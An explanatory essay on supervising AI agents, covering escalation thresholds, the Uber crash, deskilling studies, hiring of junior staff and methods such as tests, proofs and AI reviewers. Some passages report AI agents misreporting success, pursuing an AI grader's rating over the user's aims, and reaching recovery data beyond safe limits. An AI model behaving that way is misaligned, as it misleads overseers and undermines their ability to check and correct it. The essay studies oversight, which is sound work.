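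The group with constant reliability did badly at both levels, so a steady record seems to have made people complacent even when it was poor. When the computer stopped correcting faults altogether, this group improved but never caught up. The participants had two other tasks and knew the gauges were mostly automated, so someone with nothing else to do might have watched more closely. But an exception manager usually has other work too, since the arrangement is meant to free up time for it.

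### The Uber test car

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

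- About 6 seconds before impact, the operator looked down towards a phone that was streaming a television show.
- At 5.6 seconds, the car's sensors detected the pedestrian. The software classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. It discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not predict her path.
- At 1.2 seconds, the software determined that a crash was imminent. Uber had designed it to hold off hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm and to let the operator take over.
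- About 1 second before impact, the operator looked up.
- At 0.2 seconds, the delay ended. The car could no longer avoid the crash, and Uber's design ruled out emergency braking just to make a crash less severe.
- At 0.02 seconds, the operator began to steer. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds.

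This was a failure of monitoring. The car did not escalate the problem in time because its software never identified the pedestrian as a pedestrian. Even an alarm at 1.2 seconds would have left very little time to look up, understand the situation and brake. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge advised making the response automatic, and not building the system if that is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable.

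Uber had removed other protections. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during tests to avoid radar interference. Tests by Volvo and an outside laboratory suggest that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and Volvo's braking, and installed a camera system that alerts an operator who looks away for several seconds.

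### Who takes the blame

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. The board doesn't assign legal fault. Arizona prosecutors said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, as Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reports. They later charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

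In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that this pattern is common. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, a person with limited control can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the system's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing cooling water, but the control room had no gauge that directly showed the reactor's water level. The operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish points out that the plant's designers had left out the gauge and that managers had ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters.

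The Uber crash fits this argument less well. The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to do their job with bad information, while the Uber operator could see the road clearly but was watching a show. The NTSB calls this deliberate distraction but also a typical effect of automation complacency. Green objects in *Death By Uber 4* that the NTSB's report explains why a driver who had completed the route 72 times would inevitably lose vigilance, yet still names that driver as the probable cause.

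Green is right that the explanation and the verdict are in tension. But "inevitably" goes too far, because people can lose focus without starting a television show, and the operator could have chosen not to start one. Both the operator and Uber can be responsible. But punishing the operator does little to protect the next pedestrian if the company puts another person alone in the same seat and doesn't review the camera footage. An accounts office would make the same mistake if it disciplined a clerk for missing a forged invoice among thousands of unattended payments without changing the arrangement.

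### How a system decides what to pass on

Escalation spares people from watching everything, provided the system can identify which cases need a person. The simplest method is a fixed rule, such as passing on any invoice from a new supplier. With a **confidence threshold**, the system estimates how likely its answer is to be right and passes on the case if the estimate is too low.

The best threshold depends on what a review costs and what an error costs. Using the earlier symbols, w is the chance that the AI is right, d is the chance that the clerk catches an error, L is the loss from an escaped error and r is the time a review takes. Leaving aside repairs and false rejections, a review is worthwhile when

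(1 − w)dL > r

Suppose a review takes 15 minutes, the clerk catches 80% of errors, and an error that gets through wastes 300 minutes. The agent should escalate any invoice with more than a 6.25% chance of being wrong. For a large payment where an error would waste 3,000 minutes, the cut-off falls to 0.625%. A single threshold for every invoice would therefore send the clerk too many small payments, too few large ones, or both.

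The threshold works only if the agent's confidence estimates are accurate. If an agent is 97% confident about a group of invoices but gets 10% of them wrong, it will pay them all without asking. Forged invoices are especially dangerous because forgers design them to look normal, so the agent may be most confident about the invoices a person should check.

A confidence threshold also doesn't account for whether the clerk would do better. Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of being right about each of two invoices. One comes with a handwritten delivery note, which the clerk would read correctly 95% of the time. The other involves a complicated currency conversion, which the clerk would get right only 75% of the time. A threshold of 85% sends both to the clerk, but the office would make fewer mistakes if the agent handled the currency conversion itself.

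A system can learn this distinction from past cases, an approach researchers call *learning to defer*. Developers train it on records of what the AI decided, what the person decided and what was correct, and it learns to pass on cases where the person is more likely to be right. These records are hard to get. If the clerk has only seen escalated invoices, nobody knows how well the clerk would handle the others. A rule trained on one clerk's strengths also may not suit a replacement.

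### The errors nobody sees

Suppose the company grows and its agent now handles 10,000 invoices. The agent gets 200 wrong and escalates 500, including 120 of the wrong ones. The clerk catches 96 of those 120 errors.

| | Invoices | AI errors | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 500 | 120 | 96 | 24 |
| Not escalated | 9,500 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 96 | 104 |

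The agent and the clerk together catch only 48% of the errors, although each does quite well individually. An invoice the agent escalates is about 28 times as likely to be wrong as one it keeps, and the clerk catches 80% of the errors in the escalated invoices. But 80 of the 104 missed errors were in invoices the agent kept, which no person checked.

A manager who reviews only the clerk's decisions would see that the clerk catches 80% of the wrong invoices the agent escalates, and might send the clerk on a course. But even a perfect clerk would leave 80 errors, because the agent didn't escalate those invoices. If the agent escalated 160 of the wrong invoices instead of 120, the same clerk would catch 128, and 72 errors would remain.

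The office could get there by escalating more invoices, but each additional batch tends to contain fewer errors. Reviewing the first 500 takes 125 hours, or 78 minutes for each error the clerk catches. If the next 500 contain 40 errors, the clerk catches 32 of them at 234 minutes each, which is still worthwhile if an escaped error wastes 300 minutes. If the 500 after that contain only 20 errors, each catch takes 469 minutes, so the office should stop before escalating that batch.

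Larger piles may also make the clerk less effective. Nearly a quarter of the first 500 invoices are wrong, so the clerk has good reason to check carefully. If a cautious agent escalated 5,000 invoices and 190 of them were wrong, the error rate would be below 4%, and the clerk would again be searching for rare errors. A good escalation rule saves the clerk time and also keeps errors common enough that the clerk expects to find them.

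The office could look for unseen errors by auditing some of the payments that went through. If the auditor caught every error, a random audit of 95 of the 9,500 unescalated invoices would find 0.8 errors on average, and about 45% of the time it would find none. But the auditor may well miss some, because fewer than 1% of these invoices are wrong. If the auditor caught only 60% of the errors, the audit would find none about 62% of the time, and the manager might conclude that the agent makes no unescalated errors when it has made 80.

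### Whether people or AI should choose who does what

The agent chose the cases in this example, but the office could instead let the clerk choose which invoices to keep and which to hand to the agent. In experiments published in 2022, Fügener and colleagues compared the two arrangements on an image classification task. The AI was better than people on average. When it passed images to people, together they did better than the AI alone, even if the people were relatively poor at the task. People did not benefit when they chose which images to pass to the AI.

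The participants were willing to use the AI. They sensibly tried to keep the images they could handle and delegate the rest, but they misjudged which images they could handle. Fügener and colleagues call this a lack of *metaknowledge*, meaning knowledge of what one knows.

For example, a clerk working alone might get 80 of 100 invoices right, and an AI agent working alone might get 90. If the clerk keeps 50 but is no better at those than at the rest, the clerk gets 40 right and the agent gets 45 of the others right. The total is 85, five fewer than if the agent had handled all 100.

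If the agent chooses which invoices to pass on, it keeps 80 and gets 78 right. It passes on the 20 it is least sure about, of which it would have got only 12 right. The clerk gets 16 of them right, for a total of 94. A clerk who got only 13 right would still improve the result, because the clerk only has to do better than the agent on the invoices where the agent is weak, even if the agent is more accurate overall.

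This is a strong argument for letting the AI choose which cases to pass on, if it has a good measure of its own uncertainty. An image classifier produces a score for each possible answer, and developers can compare those scores with its record on thousands of labelled images. An agent that spends an hour on a varied job may have no comparable measure. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could not reliably tell when a task was beyond them, so they would have been poor at choosing what to pass on.

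### Breast screening and driverless taxis

Breast screening in Sweden shows that an AI can safely direct people's attention. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the MASAI trial, which included more than 100,000 women, an AI system scored each scan in one group for risk. The highest-scoring scans went to two radiologists and the rest to one. If a tenth of scans go to two readers, 1,000 scans take 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, a reduction of 45%.

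The trial found that this arrangement greatly reduced the reading workload and detected more cancers than standard screening. Results published in early 2026 showed that *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due, were no more common in the AI group. This result is more important, because detecting more cancers doesn't by itself show that screening missed fewer dangerous ones.

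This differed from the accounts office in three ways. A radiologist still read every scan, so no woman's result depended on the AI alone. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the benefit came from more than its choice of cases. And the researchers could use the interval cancers to count errors that nobody had noticed at the time. The closest equivalent in the accounts office is a supplier's complaint about a missing payment, but a supplier who was paid too much may never complain.

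The trial doesn't show that the AI could safely clear low-risk scans by itself. It also used one AI system in one country's screening programme, and other programmes may have different patients, equipment and radiologists.

Driverless taxis come closer to true exception handling. Waymo, which operates them in several American cities, has remote staff who answer questions from the cars, such as whether a lane is closed. The car stays in control and can wait somewhere safe for an answer. The remote worker therefore has a specific question and some time to think about it, whereas the Uber operator had only seconds to notice and react to a danger that the car had failed to recognise.

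The number of cars each remote worker can serve reflects how rarely cars ask for help, but it misses the times they should have asked and didn't. The Uber car would have looked very independent by this measure until it crashed. Crash records are a better guide to the problems that cars fail to recognise.

Requests can also arrive all at once. When a power cut in December 2025 put out traffic lights in much of San Francisco, many Waymo cars sent remote staff requests to confirm it was safe to proceed. According to Waymo, the cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars stopped in the road while they waited.

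Suppose a remote worker serves 40 cars, and each normally asks a one-minute question every two hours. The worker is busy for 20 minutes an hour. If an outage makes every car ask every ten minutes, the worker receives four hours' worth of questions each hour. The accounts office would have the same problem if its largest supplier changed banks and the agent escalated 300 invoices in a morning. The clerk would have to hold the payments until someone could review them, or approve them with about as little care as someone who has already answered 300 prompts.

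## How supervising can wear away the skill it needs

An exception manager gets little practice with ordinary cases, and after a year or two may be worse at judging the odd ones. Mitchell and colleagues think this is a general problem with supervising AI agents. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Bainbridge's work on industrial plants, and their argument has three main premises:

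1. Checking work takes the skill of doing it.
2. People need practice to gain that skill and to keep it.
3. Delegating the work takes away the practice.

If all three are true, even a careful supervisor gets worse over time, and rest wouldn't bring back the skills they've forgotten.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could spread to the AI. Developers often train models on signals such as whether users approve. If supervisors who are tired or out of practice approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward smooth output, and the next model's mistakes will be harder to catch. They describe this as a risk and haven't measured it.

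### Losing a skill, never acquiring it and failing to use it

Suppose three clerks each approve a draft in which the AI has mistaken a credit note for an invoice. Ana has lost the skill needed to catch the error. She reconciled statements by hand for ten years but hasn't done one for two years, and no longer remembers what to look for. Ben never learned the skill, because he joined last year and has only ever read AI drafts. Carla still has the skill and could have found the error in a minute, but she didn't look because the AI usually gets credit notes right.

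The office could tell them apart by asking each to reconcile a statement by hand, with plenty of time and no AI. Carla would do well. Ana and Ben would struggle, though Ana would probably improve faster with practice. The difference matters because a training course would help Ben but not Carla, who needs a reason to check the AI's work.

### What happened when doctors worked without AI

*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians in only one study, which concerned colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths on the screen. From then on, the centres used the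 AI only on randomly chosen days.

The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). They found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, but these were rare in both periods.

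The random draw can't show that AI caused the fall, because it only decided which days used AI after AI had been introduced. The study also had no comparison centres that went without AI. At the same time as the introduction, on 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

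In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have left doctors tired or short of time. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more often men, which would raise it. The fall in detection remained after adjusting for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

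On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. This was higher than the rate on days without AI in the same period, but lower than the rate before they started using AI, though that drop could be due to chance. If the doctors had only become worse at working unaided, and the AI helped as much as it has in many trials, the rate on AI days should have been above 25.3%. A busier schedule or a different mix of patients could have lowered the rates on days with and without AI.

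Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that in trials comparing AI with unaided doctors, the unaided doctors may already be doing worse than usual because they use AI on other days. This would make AI look more useful than it is. The same could happen in any test of augmentation that takes its "person alone" score from people who normally work with AI.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have been more like Carla than Ana. Venet Osmani doubts that someone with over 27 years of experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggests the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that doctors became less focused and less motivated when working without AI, citing an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping them.

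A Norwegian trial tested whether any loss of skill lasts after the AI is removed. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
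|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did significantly better with AI. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. The trial can't rule out a smaller loss, because the interval for the experienced doctors is consistent with a lasting fall to about 23%.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the effect in Poland may have been temporary. A temporary effect would fit a change of habit better than a lost skill. But the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. The two studies also used different software and counted different growths, and neither shows what ten years of AI use would do.

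### Learning with an AI that can do the task

The evidence that people may fail to acquire a skill is stronger, because it includes a randomised experiment. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior developers to complete short tasks with a Python library they didn't know. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

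The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, which is a large part of supervising coding agents. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

How people used the AI seems to have mattered a great deal. Three approaches went with average quiz scores below 40%:

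- having the AI write all the code
- starting alone, then handing over more and more of the work
- relying on the AI to find and fix errors

Three others went with averages of 65% or more:

- asking only about concepts and writing the code by hand
- asking for code and an explanation of it together
- having the AI write the code, then asking questions until it made sense

Those who asked only about concepts also finished faster than everyone except those who handed everything over. They ran into many errors but fixed them themselves, which may be why they learned more. However, only two to seven people used each approach. Participants also chose their own approach, so the keenest learners may simply have asked more questions.

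The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using the library. The experiment also tested a chat assistant, and an agent that does the whole job in the background would presumably leave the person even less to learn from.

AI doesn't always get in the way of learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI-assisted colonoscopy with doctors who had trained conventionally. The AI-trained group later did better on measures of quality, but there were only six doctors in total, so the difference may reflect the individuals. Still, trainees plausibly learn more from this kind of AI than from one that writes code, because they still do the searching and can see at once what they missed. An accounts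 office could copy this by having Ben look for the differences in a statement himself before the AI shows him any he overlooked.

### What supervisors themselves fear

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Some worried about what the company calls the "paradox of supervision", which is close to the argument by Mitchell and colleagues. Using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes coding skills that may fade with heavy use of Claude. One person worried less about being able to code alone than about being able "to safely use AI for the tasks that I care about".

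Others missed what they used to learn by accident. Someone who tracks down a hard error by hand reads a lot of irrelevant code but ends up understanding the system better, whereas Claude can take them straight to the problem. A senior engineer mostly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like, an ability they had developed by programming "the hard way". They would have been more worried earlier in their career. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way" and said only someone with experience would recognise the problem.

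Some of their colleagues disagreed. One said that AI still made them think problems through, and that testing ideas faster had helped them learn. Another admitted that their skills were fading but expected to recover them if necessary. A third didn't expect coding to go back to how it was, and thought that worrying about getting rusty made sense only if it did.

Anthropic doesn't say how many people held each view. The answers weren't anonymous, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. People can also misjudge their own skills, as the developers in METR's study misjudged their own speed, so these engineers could be overestimating or underestimating how much skill they have lost.

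### Whether checking takes the skill of doing

The opposing case starts by disputing the first premise. Someone who knows what the work is for may be able to supervise it without being able to produce it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, gives this some support. Claude read each session and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task, rather than about coding. An accountant who had never used Python would count as an expert if they told Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a program must follow and noticed a case the program handled wrongly.

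The study counts a session as a verified success if the user achieved their goal and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests.

| Users | Sessions with verified success |
|---|---|
| Novices at the task | 15% |
| Intermediate or better at the task | 28% to 33% |
| People in software occupations | 30% |
| People in other occupations | 26% |

Knowing the subject made much more difference than working in software, and most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A supervisor may therefore need a working knowledge of the subject, but not mastery of it or a background in programming.

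These figures are weaker evidence about checking than about getting things done. If a program passes its tests and the user is happy with it, the session can count as a success even if the program contains an unnoticed error. Claude also judged expertise and success from the same conversations. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. Anthropic compared sessions with work of similar kind and value, but that wouldn't remove this problem.

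The accountant also has to learn the reconciliation rules, probably by reconciling accounts. If an agent takes over that work too, the next accountant will have the same problem as the programmers. So the study weakens the first premise for coding, but the argument still applies to the subject knowledge that replaces coding as the important skill.

The third premise is also too strong, because delegating work still leaves people some kinds of practice. In the typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. They got less practice at writing code but plenty at deciding what to build and when it was finished. If supervision depends mostly on those decisions, supervising could help maintain the skill it needs.

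Some lost skills may not matter, but losing a skill is harmless to supervision only when the checks that depend on it are no longer worth doing. Several of the Anthropic engineers compared AI to the programming languages that spared their predecessors from managing a computer's memory by hand, and one added that most engineers had lost a deep understanding of memory as a result. Programmers can safely ignore most of what a programming language does for them because it so rarely goes wrong. But if an agent gets one reconciliation in ten wrong, someone still has to be able to tell which one.

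Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to follow and authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. But fast improvement might also make some of the checking unnecessary before anyone has lost much skill. Whether people lose the skill before the checking becomes unnecessary probably depends on the kind of work.

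In the meantime, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do some of their work without AI, as a few of the Anthropic engineers already do. If the clerk did one reconciliation in ten by hand, the office would lose a tenth of the time the AI saves. That loss seems small, but nobody knows whether one in ten is enough to maintain the clerk's skill.

### Where the next supervisors will come from

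Practice can maintain the skills of people who already have them, but companies also need to replace those who leave. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's study of its staff. Since early 2025, the junior share of technical hires at Anthropic has fallen from 27% to 9%, and the junior share of technical staff from 21% to 14%.

These are shares of a company that has tripled in size. If its technical departments grew at the same rate, they now have about 42 junior employees for every 21 they used to have. Anthropic may be training more juniors than before, but each can learn from a smaller share of the senior staff's work and faces more competition from Claude for simple tasks. In the 2025 survey, one senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came with questions less often, though they "definitely get their questions answered more effectively".

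There is some evidence that AI contributed to the fall. According to Wallstreetcn's summary of the study, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said in April 2026 that they had hired fewer people because of AI. Junior staff numbers also grew more slowly in roles that used Claude for more complex work. Wilmers and colleagues report that hiring managers now emphasise autonomy and judgement more and technical expertise less.

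Evidence from one company can't show that this is a general trend, especially when the company builds the AI its staff use. A fast-growing, well-known company can also attract experienced people whether or not AI has changed the work. Anthropic also benefits if customers believe that Claude can do a junior employee's job. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, at a time when the company may be about to list on the stock market.

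Evidence from the wider economy is weaker. Fortune (2026) describes separate research by Anthropic, in which young people were 14% less likely than in 2022 to find a job in occupations exposed to AI. The result was barely statistically significant, and the researchers found no systematic rise in unemployment.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says the company hires more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", The Decoder reports in *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. Those people presumably developed much of their intuition in junior jobs, often at other companies. A company can hire supervisors trained elsewhere only as long as other companies in the profession keep training them.

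A shortage could also take years to appear. In a hypothetical profession with 1,000 supervisors, 40 retire each year and 40 trainees replace them after five years of training. If the number of new trainees falls by two thirds, as the junior share of hires did at Anthropic, the number of supervisors stays the same for the first five years because existing trainees are still finishing their training. After that, the profession loses about 27 supervisors a year, and 15 years after the cut it has about 730. That might be enough if AI needs less supervision by then, but if it doesn't, new trainees will need another five years before they can supervise.

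The accounts office could protect itself by having a trainee do some of the reconciliations by hand. But it would pay for the slower work every month, and once the trainee was good enough to supervise the agent, another company could offer them a better salary.

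## Ways to make AI work cheaper to check

An office that can't find or train enough supervisors can try to reduce how much of their time it needs. It can have software check the agents' work, have a second AI review it, save people's attention for the mistakes that would do the most damage, or supervise an agent less as it builds a track record. All four methods still require some human work, and errors get through if nobody does it.

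### Tests and machine-checked proofs

A test runs a piece of work through a fixed procedure and compares the result with what it should be. The accounts office could use software to check that every entry in a reconciliation matches a record for the same amount, and that the entries add up to the difference between the two sets of books. If the software takes six hours to write and cuts the clerk's review from 15 minutes to three, after 30 reconciliations it will have saved as much time as it took to write.

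The check has to be independent of the agent. Jarmak reports on 1,750 attempts by four models at 50 coding tasks. One model submitted work every time, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of attempts. The check also has to be able to block an action. Jarmak warns that a change can go ahead even after a review has recorded a rejection. A test that only adds a warning to a payment's file is much less useful than one that blocks the transfer.

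A proof can cover every case, including those nobody thought to test. In a *proof assistant* such as Lean, a person or an AI writes a precise statement and then a proof in small steps, and the software checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this kind of checking with systems in which a language model judges the work. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions, and nobody has to read thousands of lines to be sure.

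Somebody has to read the statement being proved. Suppose an AI proves that an office's payment software never pays the same invoice twice, and the statement defines "the same invoice" as one with the same number. If a supplier resends an invoice under a new number, the software will pay it again, and the proof will still be valid. A statement can also be true because it covers nothing. Lean would accept a proof that the software correctly handles every invoice dated both before and after 1 May, since there are no such invoices.

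The same question comes up in advanced mathematics. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI researchers told him that one of their models had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time. *anaguma's Shortform* (2024), a long-running forum thread, reports that the result is for "smooth forcing", which means that an outside force acts on the fluid. Someone who wants to know what a fluid does without that force has to notice the phrase in the theorem, because it isn't a mistake and Lean wouldn't flag it.

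With a mechanical check, the person therefore has to judge whether they asked for the right thing, rather than whether the work is right. That usually takes much less reading, and it suits people who know what the work is for. The clerk may not be able to follow a proof about payment software but would see at once that suppliers sometimes renumber their invoices. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) makes a similar point about AI safety research. People can give even an untrusted AI a task that ends in a number anyone can verify, but they still have to decide which numbers are worth raising.

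Much AI work arrives without the information a reviewer needs to check it. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method for checking that a finding was new. Some of these systems may produce excellent results, but an outsider would have to redo much of the work to find out.

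### Review by another AI

A second AI can read the work and list possible problems where no mechanical check exists. This can save time because it's quicker to look into a specific complaint than to search for errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise AI-written code. It caught more bugs than people paid to review code did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They seem to have helped mainly by rejecting false complaints, though the models were much weaker than today's.

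A second reviewer adds less when it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose the first reviewer misses 30 of every 100 errors. The table uses the earlier formula for how often two partners are both wrong.

| Second reviewer | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Misses 30%, independently of the first | 9 |
| Misses 30%, with a correlation of 0.5 | 19.5 |
| Misses 60%, independently of the first | 18 |

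A second reviewer that misses twice as many errors can be slightly more useful than a more accurate one that tends to miss the same errors as the first. This is a reason not to use two copies of the same model, especially since Zöller and colleagues found that models agreed more often when they were wrong. The office could use a model from a different company, or give the second reviewer the original records without the first reviewer's comments.

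Adding reviewers also increases false alarms. If two reviewers each wrongly reject 5% of good work, their errors are independent, and either can send work back, nearly 10% of good work will be sent back.

Agreement between reviewers can be misleading when most of the work is good. Jarmak gives an example in which two automated graders both pass 85 pieces of work out of 100, both fail five and disagree about ten. They agree 90% of the time, but two graders that each passed 90% of the work at random would agree 82% of the time. Two graders that passed everything would always agree and catch no errors. An office that wants to know what its AI reviewers miss has to plant known errors in the work and count how many both reviewers miss.

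An agent may also produce work that appeals more to the reviewer than to the person who asked for it. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is one commentator's impression, but the danger is real for an office that relies on the grader's score.

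### Judging work with no agreed right answer

AI reviewers have had more trouble with open-ended work, such as deciding which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart.

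Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The other models did about as well as guessing, although the margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points either way. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of agents. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people.

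Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two proposals changed the models' estimates by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the question they were written for, though the models had been told not to focus on this. Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it did much worse than guessing on the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

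The human standard is also unreliable. Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions and the filtering. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the models had used few words of reasoning and couldn't search the web. Both researchers and models might do better with more time. The test also measures which proposals researchers like, and nobody has carried out the proposed research to see whether they were right.

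Models do far better when they can run an experiment and see the result. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight AI research problems and another AI carried them out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing power (a ratio of 2.3, interval 1.15 to 4.37). *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published but mostly failed to choose better questions.

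These results suggest asking an AI reviewer whether a method will answer a question, and having a person decide whether the question is worth answering. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact boundary between the two roles, because the three tests differ in almost every other way.

### Spending attention where mistakes matter most

People can also reduce the burden by choosing which work to check carefully. Osmani suggests that programmers consider how much damage a change could do, how long the code will stay in use and how many people need to understand it. A prototype that its author will rewrite next week may need little more than tests, while someone needs to carefully read a change to a payment system that a team will maintain for ten years.

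Suppose the clerk has two hours to review 40 of the month's 400 invoices, at three minutes each. An error would waste 3,000 minutes on any of the 20 invoices for large payments, and 300 minutes on any of the others. One invoice in 100 is wrong, whatever its size, and the clerk catches 80% of the errors in the invoices they read. If the clerk picks 40 at random, the reviews prevent an average loss of 139 minutes, slightly more than the 120 minutes they take. If the clerk reads all 20 large ones and 20 of the others, the reviews prevent an average loss of 528 minutes.

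A thief who knows the limit can stay below it, and an agent could split a large payment into several small ones for innocent reasons. Some reviews should therefore be random, so that nobody can predict which invoices the clerk will pick.

**Making actions reversible** lowers the damage from an error, so fewer reviews are worthwhile. In the earlier example of escalation, a 15-minute review was worthwhile if an invoice had more than a 6.25% chance of being wrong. Suppose the bank now holds every payment for a day, and cancelling a wrong one takes ten minutes. If someone notices half of the wrong payments in time, the average loss from an error falls from 300 minutes to 155, and the cut-off rises to about 12%. The delay only helps if someone looks at the payments while the bank holds them.

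Whatever is used to undo an agent's mistakes also has to be out of the agent's reach. Jarmak describes a database incident in which the main data and the recovery data were exposed to the same failure. A warning in the agent's instructions wouldn't have changed that, because the agent could still reach both. An accounts agent that can edit payment records, for example, shouldn't be able to edit their backups.

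**Batching.** A clerk who approves an AI's requests can save up similar ones and answer them together. If it takes three minutes to return to a subject and one minute to make each decision, 30 separate interruptions take 120 minutes, while three batches of ten take 39. A batch may also make an odd case easier to spot, such as the one payment out of ten that goes to a new bank account. But urgent requests have to wait, and a clerk who approves all ten with one click can make ten mistakes at once.

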